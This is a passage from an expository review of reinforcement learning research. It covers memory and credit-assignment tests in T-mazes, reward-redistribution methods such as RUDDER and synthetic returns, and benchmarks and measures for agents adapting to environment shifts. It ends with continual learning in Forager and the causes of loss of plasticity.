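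Ni and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on both mazes with a variant of DQN, using ten random seeds for each. One used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network, and the other used a small GPT-2-style transformer whose window covered the whole episode. In the passive maze, the transformer solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, but the LSTM agent's return fell below 0.5 at 250 steps. Forgetting the cue can't fully explain this, because an agent that only guesses still gets 0.5. The LSTM agent must sometimes have failed to walk down the corridor on schedule.

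In the active maze, both agents failed at 250 steps. The transformer did better than the LSTM at around 100 steps. More than one layer helped up to that length but not beyond it, and four layers did no better than two. Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. The transformer had enough memory to solve much longer passive mazes, and its return in the active maze showed that it could reach the junction.

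The active maze tests memory and credit assignment together, so this argument isolates credit assignment by comparing it with the passive maze, which tests only memory. The comparison isn't exact. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue in every episode and can practise using it. In the active maze, an untrained agent sees the cue only when it happens to step left, and stepping left doesn't help until the agent has learned to use the cue. The agent therefore has to learn both skills together, which may be harder than learning either one alone. "Umbrella length" is a cleaner test of credit assignment because it requires no memory.

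The memory result was much weaker when the agents had to learn from images. In a grid version of Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a coloured square, spends a long middle phase collecting apples for small rewards, and then has to pick the matching square from three. Beyond 120 steps, the transformer collected more apples than the LSTM and picked the right square slightly more often, but its success rate was close to the one in three expected from guessing. Longer episodes contain more apples, so the final reward is a smaller share of the return and harder to learn from. In Key-to-Door, a similar task in which the agent has to fetch a key before the apple phase, both agents struggled at 250 steps and the transformer was better at medium lengths, as in the active maze.

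Ni and colleagues also tested masked control tasks in the physics simulator PyBullet, which require little memory or learning from delayed consequences. In these tasks, a robot receives frequent rewards but observes only its positions or only its velocities. The transformer agent learned more slowly than the LSTM agent on most of them, so its advantage in the passive maze doesn't mean that transformers are the better choice for partially observable tasks in general.

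### Noise, windows and altered mazes

The two lengths measure distance but not other sources of difficulty. Ni and colleagues point out that memory length doesn't reflect how much information the agent has to store or how noisy its observations are, and that credit assignment length doesn't reflect the variance of the rewards in between. They also have no practical program for calculating the lengths of an arbitrary task. They tested only one small transformer design, with agents that learned by acting and built no model of the environment.

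The variance strongly affects how well agents learn in practice. Hung and colleagues had earlier used a 3D task called Active Visual Match, in which the agent must find a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then pick the matching colour. When the apples were worth nothing, an agent with a large external memory and little discounting solved the task. It learned more slowly when apples were worth one point each, and it failed when they were worth five, as did two other agents. The delay was the same in all three cases. In their 3D version of Key-to-Door, even an LSTM agent without discounting learned to fetch the key if the apple rewards varied little between episodes, but its performance fell steadily as Hung and colleagues increased the variance. A failure at 250 steps in a task with apples therefore can't be attributed to the delay alone.

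A transformer can remember only what is in its window, and in the passive maze the window covered the whole episode. The 1,500-step result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to pick out one early observation from a long window, but not that it can keep information after the window has moved on. A later paper, *Decision Titan* (2026), tests a Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes instead of by acting, in a T-maze that requires remembering a cue for six steps. With a window of five steps, the agent failed. A version with an extra memory that continues to train while the agent acts solved the maze.

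A long window isn't always enough either. Shchendrigin and colleagues found that GTrXL, a transformer adapted for reinforcement learning, had a low success rate on Endless T-Maze even when its window was longer than the episode. They suspect GTrXL is unstable when rewards are rare, since it did well on Color-Cubes, where rewards and penalties come regularly. The passive maze also penalises wasted steps immediately, so the transformer's success there may have depended partly on frequent feedback.

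Attention may have helped for another reason. According to *Memo* (2025), agents that repeatedly summarise the past need more training because the error signal has to pass back through every memory update, whereas attention connects a late step directly to an early one. *Memo* calls this an advantage in credit assignment, but it is referring to the path of the training signal inside the network, which is different from credit assignment as Ni and colleagues define it. By their definition, the credit assignment length in *Memo*'s T-maze test is 1, because the agent can only walk forward until the final turn.

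Later papers, including *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), have also used both mazes as test tasks, but a small change can stop the mazes from testing memory separately from credit assignment. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes a passive maze that gives a reward of 1 for a correct turn and 0 for an incorrect one, and allows just enough steps to reach the end. Unless wasted steps also carry a penalty, a single step backwards makes success impossible but doesn't affect the reward until the final step. The credit assignment length is then the whole episode, and a failure may no longer be due to memory.

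### Bringing the reward closer to the action

If the delay itself is the obstacle, the learning algorithm can create a signal closer in time to the action responsible for the outcome. Researchers have tried at least three ways of doing this, and each first succeeded in a toy task.

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains an LSTM to predict the total return of an episode from the part seen so far. It then replaces the original rewards with the changes in that prediction:

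$$\tilde r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

Suppose an agent picks up a key in half of its episodes, and the key always leads to a reward of 5. At the start, the network predicts 2.5. When the agent takes the key, the prediction rises to 5, so that action immediately receives a reward of 2.5. Opening the door adds no reward, because the prediction is already 5. The changes add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the actual return. Each policy therefore keeps its original average return. A poor predictor can slow learning by placing rewards at the wrong steps, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

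In Trace-Back, one of the toy tasks, the agent must accept a loss to receive a later gain. Moving up and then right brings −50 immediately and +150 at the end, while any other opening brings +50 and nothing more. The later moves are random. Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that passes each correction back over several steps, needed about 14,700 episodes when the delay was 6 steps and 187,000 when it was 20. RUDDER needed about 1,000 and 1,100 episodes for the same delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the advantage exponential, but over this range the figures for Q(λ) grow roughly with the square of the delay, and the grid also grew with the delay. They left Monte Carlo learning out of this comparison, although they note that it solves the task very quickly. In another toy task, designed so that unrelated rewards would make the returns noisy, RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo learning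 as well.

Temporal value transport, the method of Hung and colleagues, uses the agent's own recall. The agent stores its experiences in an external memory and learns to look them up with attention. If it looks something up strongly enough at a later step $t'$, the algorithm adds part of the value it predicts at that point to the rewards at the earlier steps $t$ that it recalled:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \rho\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

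Here $w_{t'}(t)$ is the attention given to the memory from step $t$, and $\rho$ is a constant that reduces the amount. The algorithm skips very recent steps, which ordinary learning can already handle. In Key-to-Door, the agent first picks up the key by chance in a few episodes. At the door, it learns to recall whether it has the key, because this helps it predict the reward. The algorithm uses that recall to send value back to the step when the agent took the key, and the agent begins to fetch the key deliberately. With apples worth five points each, this agent learned both Key-to-Door and Active Visual Match, while the comparison agents did not do so reliably.

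Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, use a regression instead. Their network explains each reward as the sum of a part due to the present state and contributions from earlier states:

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t) \sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

The gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1, determines whether the past matters at this step. Once the network has learned a state's contribution $c(s)$, the agent receives it as an extra reward on entering that state, however far off the real reward is. In a grid version of Key-to-Door with 60 steps of apple collecting, an ordinary agent learned to gather the apples but not to fetch the key consistently. The agent with synthetic returns learned both, and its extra reward rose sharply when it took the key. In Catch, where the player moves a paddle under falling balls, Raposo and colleagues withheld all rewards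 until the end of 20 attempts. The ordinary agent averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps, while the agent with synthetic returns reached a perfect 20 after 60 million.

This kind of regression finds states that predict reward, which may not be the states that cause it. If the agent always walks past a lamp on its way to the key, the network could credit the lamp. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which state gets the credit when several predict the same reward. The gate also assumes that past states matter at only one later point, which is true of a single locked door but not of many other tasks.

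### From toy delays to larger games

RUDDER's results in larger games were mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to PPO and trained on 52 Atari games with three seeds each. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and higher without it in 23. The gains were large in four games they selected for their delayed rewards: Bowling rose from 56 to 192, Venture from 820 to 1,350, Seaquest from 1,616 to 4,770 and Solaris from 616 to 1,827. But the score in Hero fell by about half, and they found that the network was placing rewards at the wrong moments. A well-designed toy task with one clear cause rarely produces this kind of error.

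Skiing is a harder test of delay. The player steers through gates, and the penalty for all missed gates comes as a single sum at the end. RUDDER made no difference there (−29,978 with it, −29,977 without), possibly because it redistributed rewards only within stretches of about 500 frames. An agent with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the same agent without them failed to learn. The best run of Agent57, the earlier record holder, had needed 43.5 billion. These figures are from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report large differences between seeds and sensitivity to settings. They also had to change the training procedure and make the agent ignore the game's own rewards. In Pong, where delay is not a problem, synthetic returns neither helped nor hurt.

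The larger tasks on which Hung and colleagues tested temporal value transport were 3D worlds of their own design. They didn't test it on Atari. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, use it to open a door and see a colour, and then match that colour, with a long phase of collecting apples after each of the first two stages. Only the agent with value transport learned the whole sequence. On a separate set of tasks that suit ordinary learning, it usually performed as well as the same agent without transport, and slightly worse on one. Raposo and colleagues argue that very long delays, such as those in the Atari game Skiing, would be difficult or impossible for this method because the earlier event and the later recall must fall within the same stretch of training data.

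Success on a toy delay task didn't show which method would work in a larger game. In small worlds, RUDDER and synthetic returns both handled delays that ordinary agents couldn't, but only synthetic returns improved performance in Skiing, and not reliably.

Other researchers seem to have adopted the test tasks more readily than the methods. Ni and colleagues took Visual Match from Hung's group and the grid version of Key-to-Door from Raposo's, but trained only standard algorithms on them. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) does include a new implementation of RUDDER, using an LSTM with 16 units. It still runs on a toy problem, with inputs that include an item's brand, whether it has been repaired and two counters for transport. These closely match the example of repairing and delivering watches that Arjona-Medina and colleagues used to introduce RUDDER eight years earlier.

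## How do designers make the environment change, and how is adaptation measured?

Most of the mazes and memory tasks described so far keep the same rules however long the agent trains. To study adaptation, a designer changes the rules after the agent has learned them. The designer has to decide what to change, whether to warn the agent, and what counts as having adapted. These choices can determine which agent scores best.

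### Five things that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by splitting a single step of interaction into its parts. The probability of a state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$ occurring together is

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

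A designer can change any factor on the right and leave the others alone. The factor $p(s)$ matters only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics determine every later state. An agent's policy changes whenever it learns, but Wibowo and colleagues don't count learning as a shift in the action factor. They count only changes in how the policy runs, such as rounding its numbers more coarsely to save computation.

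All five shifts occur in the same 30-by-30 grid, which has ten obstacles and a target. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can move in four directions or stay still.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stay still | Obstacles move one square per step |
| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |
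| Observation | The view matches the agent's surroundings | The view is displaced by one square along both axes |
| Running of the policy | Exact action scores | Rounded action scores |

An agent can encounter something different at every step without there being a shift in this sense. If the obstacles had always moved one square per step, for example, the rule would be the same throughout. The classification also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Wibowo and colleagues classify a new background colour as a change in the starting state, a new camera angle as a change in the observations, and noise added to the agent's chosen action as a change in the dynamics.

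Designers can change the environment between training and testing, for example by moving a strip of lava, or while the agent is still learning. The change can be abrupt or gradual. If the target moves one square every hundred episodes, an agent may keep up without a clear drop in performance. A signal, such as a light that comes on when the rules change, lets an agent with experience of both sets of rules choose the right behaviour immediately. A single change tests whether the agent recovers, while repeated switches, as in the continual-learning environment Forager, also show whether it can reuse what it learned earlier.

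A silent change may leave the observations exactly as before. In an example by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera now mirrors the scene, so the agent still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time. It can discover the change only by moving and noticing that the picture shifts the wrong way.

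### Blocked paths and shortcuts

Some changes make an agent's old behaviour fail, while others only make a better option available. An early paper by Sutton, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, used a maze for each kind of change. The agents learned a model of the maze and practised in it, taking ten simulated steps for every real one. In the blocking maze, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. In the shortcut maze, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path before a shorter one opened, and the long path stayed open.

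Sutton compared three agents. Dyna-Q− used Q-learning and always chose the action that looked best. Dyna-Q+ did the same but added a bonus to the reward in its updates:

$$r + \epsilon \sqrt{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An action untried for 900 steps has a bonus of $30\epsilon$, compared with $3\epsilon$ after nine steps. Practice with the model spreads the bonus back to the squares leading there, so the agent can plan a trip to a part of the maze it hasn't tried recently. The third agent, Dyna-AHC, learned a policy and state values separately and had no bonus.

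In the blocking maze, both Q-learning agents found the new path after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC earned almost nothing more. In the shortcut maze, only Dyna-Q+ found the better route. The other two kept earning rewards at their old rate, so they had no drop in reward to learn from. Exploration slightly lowered Dyna-Q+'s reward rate before the shortcut opened. Sutton expected Dyna-Q+ to eventually do worse than Dyna-Q− if the maze never changed, and suggested that an agent might learn how large $\epsilon$ should be. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski later derived exploration bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and tested them against Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

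*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of experiment into a general tool. It works with MiniGrid, a popular family of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, and changes the rules at an episode the researcher chooses. It includes eleven ready-made changes. Barrier changes make the best solution longer, for example by requiring two keys for a door instead of one. Shortcut changes make it shorter, for example by leaving the door unlocked. Delta changes leave its length the same, for example by making a different key open the door. *NovGrid* changes how the world works but leaves the rewards and the goal the same. *NS-Gym* (2025) is a more recent toolkit for changing environments, with standardised problems and a leaderboard.

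In a demonstration, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with two keys, then changed which key opened the door. The agent's average reward fell to 0.05, compared with zero for a random agent, and rose to 0.22 after one more episode of learning. It leveled off after about 300,000 further steps at around 0.8, which was lower than before the change.

In NovGrid, the new rules apply from the start of an episode. *AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) changes them during an episode, in response to the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in the same place for too long, its key stops working and a coloured tile appears that unlocks the door instead. If it remains inactive, the grid grows, for example from 4×4 to 6×6, and the agent returns to the start. The paper describes the design and an idealised course of learning, but gives no results from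 trained agents. Agents would be hard to compare in such a world, because one that never stops moving never encounters the change. A high score could mean that an agent adapted well or that its rules never changed.

### How quickly should an agent change its mind?

In the shortcut maze, an agent has to explore to find out that anything has changed. The earlier two-lever example removes this need and leaves only the question of how much evidence the agent should require before changing its behaviour. Suppose the levers still pay out with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but now have a 2 per cent chance of swapping after every pull. The agent knows that exactly one lever is good at any time, so a failure on one is as informative as a success on the other, and the agent never has to pull a lever just to gather information.

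Let $p$ be the probability, for an ideal observer, that its current lever is the good one. A failure changes $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p)}$$

and the possibility of a swap before the next pull then changes it to $0.98\,p' + 0.02\,(1-p')$. Starting from 95 per cent, a run of failures has this effect:

| Failures in a row | $p$ after the failure | $p$ before the next pull |
|---|---|---|
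| 1 | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 21.3% | 22.5% |

After two failures the current lever is still slightly the better choice, but after a third the other lever is better, so the observer switches. A long run of earlier successes makes little difference, because the constant possibility of a swap keeps $p$ below 97.4 per cent, and three failures are still enough to make the observer switch from there. An observer who assumed that the levers never swapped would need a hundred failures to cancel out a hundred successes.

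A learner that gives equal weight to all its past experience has much the same problem. Suppose it has pulled the good lever 1,000 times and its average payout is 0.8. The levers then swap and stay swapped. After $n$ more pulls, its expected estimate is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1000 + 0.2\,n}{1000 + n}$$

This falls to 0.5, where the learner should change levers, at $n = 1000$. By then the levers in this world would normally have swapped about twenty more times.

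A learner with a fixed step size $\alpha$, as in Q-learning, gives more weight to recent results. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected estimate after the swap is

$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

This is 0.519 after six pulls and 0.487 after seven.

The faster learner's estimate is noisier when nothing has changed. A single payout from the good lever has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Each update shrinks the existing error and adds new noise, so in the long run the variance $v$ of the estimate satisfies

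$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 \times 0.16, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v = \frac{0.16\,\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09, compared with 0.013 for the average of 1,000 pulls. An error of that size rarely makes the learner leave the good lever, because the estimate would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a single failure always takes the estimate for the current lever below 0.5, so the learner changes levers after every failure. If the levers never swap, it is on the good lever only 80 per cent of the time and earns $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ per pull, instead of the 0.8 it would earn by staying there.

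The ideal observer also makes some unnecessary switches. Even if the good lever stays good, it will fail three times in a row after 155 pulls on average. The observer usually loses little by switching, because one failure on the other lever raises the probability that the first lever is good from 22.5 to 54 per cent, and the observer switches back.

### Measures of adaptation

Researchers use several measures of how an agent copes with a shift:

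- Immediate drop: the fall in performance at the shift, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions.
- Recovery time: the number of steps or episodes until performance reaches a chosen level again.
- Cumulative regret: the total reward lost compared with the best policy for the rules in force at each step.
- Final performance: the level at the end of the test, or after learning has levelled off.
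- Retention: performance on the old task after the agent has learned the new one.

If $\rho_t$ is the agent's expected reward at step $t$ and $\rho_t^*$ is that of the best policy under the current rules, cumulative regret is

$$\sum_t (\rho_t^* - \rho_t)$$

In Sutton's shortcut maze, Dyna-Q−'s performance does not drop when the shortcut opens, so its recovery time is zero. Only its regret shows its failure to adapt, because regret is measured against $\rho_t^*$, which rises at that point.

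In the lever task, recovery time and regret can rank the same two agents differently. The learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ usually changes levers one or two pulls after a swap, while the one with $\alpha = 0.1$ needs about seven. Each pull on the wrong lever loses 0.6 on average. If the levers swap every 50 pulls, the faster learner loses about 6.4 between swaps, mostly through unnecessary switching, and the slower one loses about 4.6. If they swap every ten pulls, the losses are about 1.6 and 2.7, so the faster learner also has the lower regret. Neither learner is better at adapting in general, and the designer's choice of how often the levers swap may determine which one has the lower regret.

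Wibowo and colleagues found similar disagreements when they trained DQN, PPO and A2C in their grid. The shift came after episode 250 and training continued to episode 400, with five runs for each combination of agent and shift. They counted an agent as recovered when its success rate reached 0.90. These are the average results when the obstacles began to move:

| Agent | Success before the shift | Recovery time (episodes) | Success at the end | Combined score |
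|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.958 | 91.0 | 0.912 | 0.837 |
| A2C | 0.813 | 90.0 | 0.436 | 0.446 |
| PPO | 0.734 | 83.6 | 0.404 | 0.386 |

PPO has the shortest recovery time but the worst final performance, while DQN has the longest recovery time and the best final performance. The definition of recovery time probably explains much of this. A run gets a recovery time of zero if its success rate never falls below its own average before the shift, so a run that was already doing badly can get a zero by continuing to do badly. A run that falls below that average and never recovers gets 150, the full length of the test. The averages mix these zeros and 150s with actual recovery times, and a difference of seven episodes across five runs is small in any case.

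Wibowo and colleagues also measured the immediate drop in a way that limits it to 0.02. They averaged each run's success rate over the previous 50 episodes, so one new episode can't change the average by more than that. When DQN's starting position moved to a different side of the grid, its immediate drop was exactly 0.020, the maximum possible, and its success rate later fell to 0.29.

The last column of the table combines several measures in what Wibowo and colleagues call the shift adaptation score:

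$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end, $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery time out of $H = 150$ episodes, and $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted toward the average before it, so it partly measures how good the agent was before it had to adapt. For example, DQN's average success rate after the shift in observations was 0.44, but its $Z_{\text{final}}$ was 0.64 because it had averaged 0.96 beforehand.

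No agent scored highest on all five shifts, so an agent that copes well with one kind of change may cope badly with another. DQN did best when the dynamics or rewards changed, A2C when the starting position changed, and PPO when the observations or the way the policy was run changed. Scores varied widely between runs, so some of these rankings may be unreliable, but DQN's lead when the obstacles began to move was large.

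It is hard to say which kind of change is worst for a given agent, because the sizes of different shifts aren't comparable. Wibowo and colleagues cite tests of PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the agent's return by 84 per cent when added to its observations and by 34 per cent when added to its actions. The observation noise may have been a larger disturbance, even though its standard deviation was the same.

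*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports another conflict between measures, here between speed of adaptation and final success rate. Agents in its grid collect materials and craft a pogo stick. The study compared two hybrid agents, which follow a plan and begin learning when one of its actions fails, with two transfer agents, which continue training the network from the original task. After one change, an agent could trade only if it left an empty square between itself and the trader. The hybrids adapted in about 96,000 and 103,000 steps, while the transfer agents took 227,000 and 351,000. But one of the transfer agents reached the highest final success rate, 99 per cent, compared with 95 and 96 per cent for the hybrids.

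Goel and colleagues conclude that hybrids adapted faster to every change, but their figures include an exception. When the crafting table caught fire and the agent had to fetch water, the simpler transfer agent adapted in 127,000 steps, while the hybrids needed more than 250,000. The hybrids also never responded to a chest containing all the necessary materials. Their old plan still worked, so nothing prompted them to learn. Dyna-Q− didn't look for the shortcut for the same reason.

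None of these results measures retention. Balloch and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, adapting to a change requires an agent to perform well only in the world as it is now. How reasonable that is depends on whether the old conditions might return. In the experiment where the original key stops working, a researcher could test retention by making that key work again. An agent that has kept its old skill should recover faster than it first learned.

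### Telling adaptation from a policy that already works

A recovery curve alone doesn't show what caused the recovery. Researchers can compare the agent with several controls.

One baseline for measuring adaptation is an agent that never experiences the shift. In the experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, PPO's average success rate rose from 0.733 to 0.756 after its view was displaced. But PPO was still improving when the shift came, and it did better over the whole run without any shift, so the rise doesn't show that the displacement helped.

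Researchers can freeze a copy of the agent just before the shift to measure how well the old policy works under the new rules. If the frozen copy does as well as the agent that keeps learning, the success doesn't come from learning after the shift. For an agent with memory, researchers need two copies with frozen weights, one that keeps its memory and one whose memory is regularly wiped. Otherwise, adaptation through memory could look like a policy that never needed to adapt. Wibowo and colleagues count the use of memory as adaptation. Their example is RL², a recurrent agent that trained on small mazes and used its memory to improve over repeated attempts at new ones, without changing its weights.

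Comparing an adapting agent with one trained from scratch under the new rules shows whether earlier learning helped. Balloch and colleagues' agent took 300,000 steps to recover. If a fresh agent needed a million, earlier learning would have helped, but if it needed only 200,000, old habits would have slowed the adapting agent down. Goel and colleagues trained their transfer agents for 4 million steps on the original task, and even the slowest took only about 854,000 to adapt to a change. This suggests that earlier learning helped, but a fresh agent might also have learned the changed task faster than the original task.

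The best possible result comes from an oracle, an agent that is told about the change and already knows the best policy for the new rules. In the two-lever world, the oracle switches levers immediately and loses nothing. An ideal observer that isn't told about the change and starts 95 per cent sure of its lever has to see at least three failures before switching, so its expected loss is at least $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. No agent with the same information and confidence could do better on average across all the swaps and false alarms, so this loss shouldn't count as a failure to adapt.

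Even with these controls, researchers need to know what the agent encountered in training. Balloch and colleagues note that moving the goal may cause little drop in performance if the agent trained on randomised grids. Such an agent has already learned to head for the goal wherever it is. Goel and colleagues therefore define novelty relative to the agent. A flipped room layout is new to an agent that has memorised a route, but may not be new to one that steers by its distance from nearby objects.

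A policy can also work in both conditions without doing well in both. In the shortcut maze, the long path works before and after the change, so an agent that always takes it appears perfectly robust even though it never uses the shortcut. A change may also become familiar. Aryan and colleagues expect that, over many episodes, an agent in AbideGym will learn first to use the key, then the coloured tile, and finally whichever is more convenient. By then, the agent has learned that the key can break. It may still need memory to recognise which rule applies, but it no longer has to discover a new one.

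If the only goal is for the agent to work, a policy that covers both conditions may be better than one that has to adapt, because it avoids the drop in performance when conditions change. But its success doesn't show that the agent could handle a change outside its training. To test that, the designer has to leave a whole kind of change out of training, not just another example of a familiar kind, and then compare the agent with its frozen copy. If the frozen copy succeeds, the old policy generalises to the new conditions. If only the agent that keeps learning or using its memory succeeds, it has adapted.

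## What happens to agents that must keep learning in a changing, partly hidden world?

Most of the adaptation tests described so far change the rules once and then give the agent time to learn the new ones. An agent that recovers from one change may still fail after the twentieth. In a large enough world, an agent may never finish learning even if the rules stay the same.

### A world larger than the agent

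Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out this idea in 2024 as the Big World Hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarizes an earlier talk in which Javed claimed that the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent in many problems, though not all. In these problems, the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are a promising approach.

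Suppose an agent moves through a grid of 2,500 squares but has a table with room for only 25. It does best by storing values for the squares around it and overwriting them as it moves. Researchers call this constant readjustment "tracking". If we freeze the table, the agent behaves well in one neighbourhood and badly everywhere else, although nothing in the grid has changed.

In common benchmarks, the agent is larger than the environment. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that an Atari game needs 128 bytes of working memory and a 4-kilobyte program. The original DQN network for playing such games has over 1.7 million weights.

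The big world hypothesis holds that the world will always be too big for an agent to model fully. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which suggests that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained broadly enough in simulation might need no further learning in the real world. One reply is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so the world it has to model grows too. Toy environments can't settle this dispute, but they can show how agents cope if the big world hypothesis is true.

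### Jelly Bean World, Forager and AgarCL

Jelly Bean World, which Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell introduced in 2020, is an endless grid that the program generates as the agent explores. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it collects some objects and avoids others. The objects' rewards may drift or change completely. The program uses more memory as the agent explores. Tang and colleagues know of only two papers that have used it.

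Their own environment, Forager, has a fixed grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent can walk in one direction forever. The agent gathers mushrooms and sees only a square area centred on itself. The designer chooses the width of this view, where and how quickly mushrooms regrow, and whether their rewards change, as they might if food spoiled or the agent's needs shifted.

Forager deliberately leaves out physics, realistic images, and Jelly Bean World's scents and view-blocking objects. The published experiments contain only walls and things to eat, so they don't test whether agents can learn to push or carry objects, or to combine skills. Tang and colleagues argue that richer physics would not be worth the computation, since current algorithms already fail on the simple grid. AgarCL is a more complex alternative based on the video game Agar.io, with several agents, changing dynamics and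 detailed images. According to Tang and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated successful learning in it, which makes it hard to use for comparing remedies.

To check whether a fixed grid was too small to imitate an endless one, they built a version of Forager with a thousand squares on each side, where jelly beans were worth +1 and onions −1. They trained DQN in both worlds for 10 million steps, with 30 runs in each. The learning curves were similar, and DQN ended at about the level of a program that searches for the nearest jelly bean. Its performance showed no obvious decline, so training for a long time didn't by itself harm this agent.

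### A view too narrow to see the better food

The first main experiment varies only the width of the agent's view. Morels, worth +30, grow on one side of the grid and take a long time to regrow. Oyster mushrooms, worth +1, and deathcaps, worth −1, grow on the other side and regrow quickly. The agent should eat oysters and cross over whenever there are morels. Since it can collect at most one mushroom per step, a single morel is worth more than all the oysters it could miss on a detour of fewer than 30 steps.

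Tang and colleagues trained DQN for 500,000 steps with views from 3 to 15 squares wide. They averaged the results over 30 runs, with 95 per cent bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the runs. With the widest views, DQN did about as well as Search Oracle, a program that sees the whole grid and fetches morels whenever they are available. With a view of 7 squares, DQN ate almost only oysters and rarely visited the morels. With 3 or 5 squares, it couldn't see across the gap between the two areas and wandered without seeming to seek rewards.

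The rules of this world don't change in hidden ways. An agent with a narrow view has to remember where the morels grow and go to check on them, but DQN has no memory for doing this. The experiment includes no recurrent agent, so it doesn't show whether memory would be enough. The agent would also have to learn that a trip with no immediate reward can lead to reward later.

### Rewards that switch every 250,000 steps

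The second experiment adds a hidden change. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in two areas, and their rewards switch every 250,000 steps:

| | Purple, top | Orange, top | Purple, bottom | Orange, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Second phase | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

Every column averages −5. A fixed policy that ignores past rewards eats each kind as often in one phase as in the other, so in the long run it can't do better than eating nothing. The agents receive their last reward as an input, but it indicates the current phase for only one step after a meal. To do better than that consistently, they need either a longer memory or continual changes to their weights.

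DQN generally earned more reward than PPO, and neither earned as much as a search program with access to every reward. DQN's reward fell slightly over 10 million steps, while PPO's kept falling as the switches accumulated. The environment alternated between the same two phases, so harder later tasks can't explain PPO's decline. These results are again averages over 30 runs, with 95 per cent intervals.

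Tang and colleagues also froze copies of both agents after 5 million steps. The frozen copies earned less than the agents that kept learning, and could forage effectively only in the area that was profitable when their weights were frozen. So even PPO was still relearning after 20 phases, though less and less well.

### Why a network stops learning

This decline is called loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gradually loses its ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills but may learn new ones as easily as ever. Researchers have proposed several causes.

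Some units in the network may stop contributing. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise. If training moves its weights so far that the input is negative for every observation, the output is always zero. The error signal through the unit is then zero too, so training on the same observations can't revive it. To detect nearly inactive units, researchers compare each one's average absolute output $\bar h_i$ with the mean for its layer of $N$ units:

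$$s_i = \frac{\bar h_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bar h_k}$$

A unit counts as dormant if $s_i$ is below a small threshold, such as 0.01.

Growing weights can also slow learning. Many networks use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output essentially unchanged but halves the gradient. A plain gradient step is then half as long while the weights are twice as large, so the step changes their direction only a quarter as much.

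Another explanation is that long training can erode the variety among units that a new network gets from its random weights. Another concerns Adam, the most widely used optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. After an abrupt change, these averages point the wrong way. Tang and colleagues also list poor tuning and changes in the size of the values the network has to predict.

The remedies follow from these explanations. One of them, known as L2 Init, adds a penalty for moving away from the initial weights $\theta_0$:

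$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

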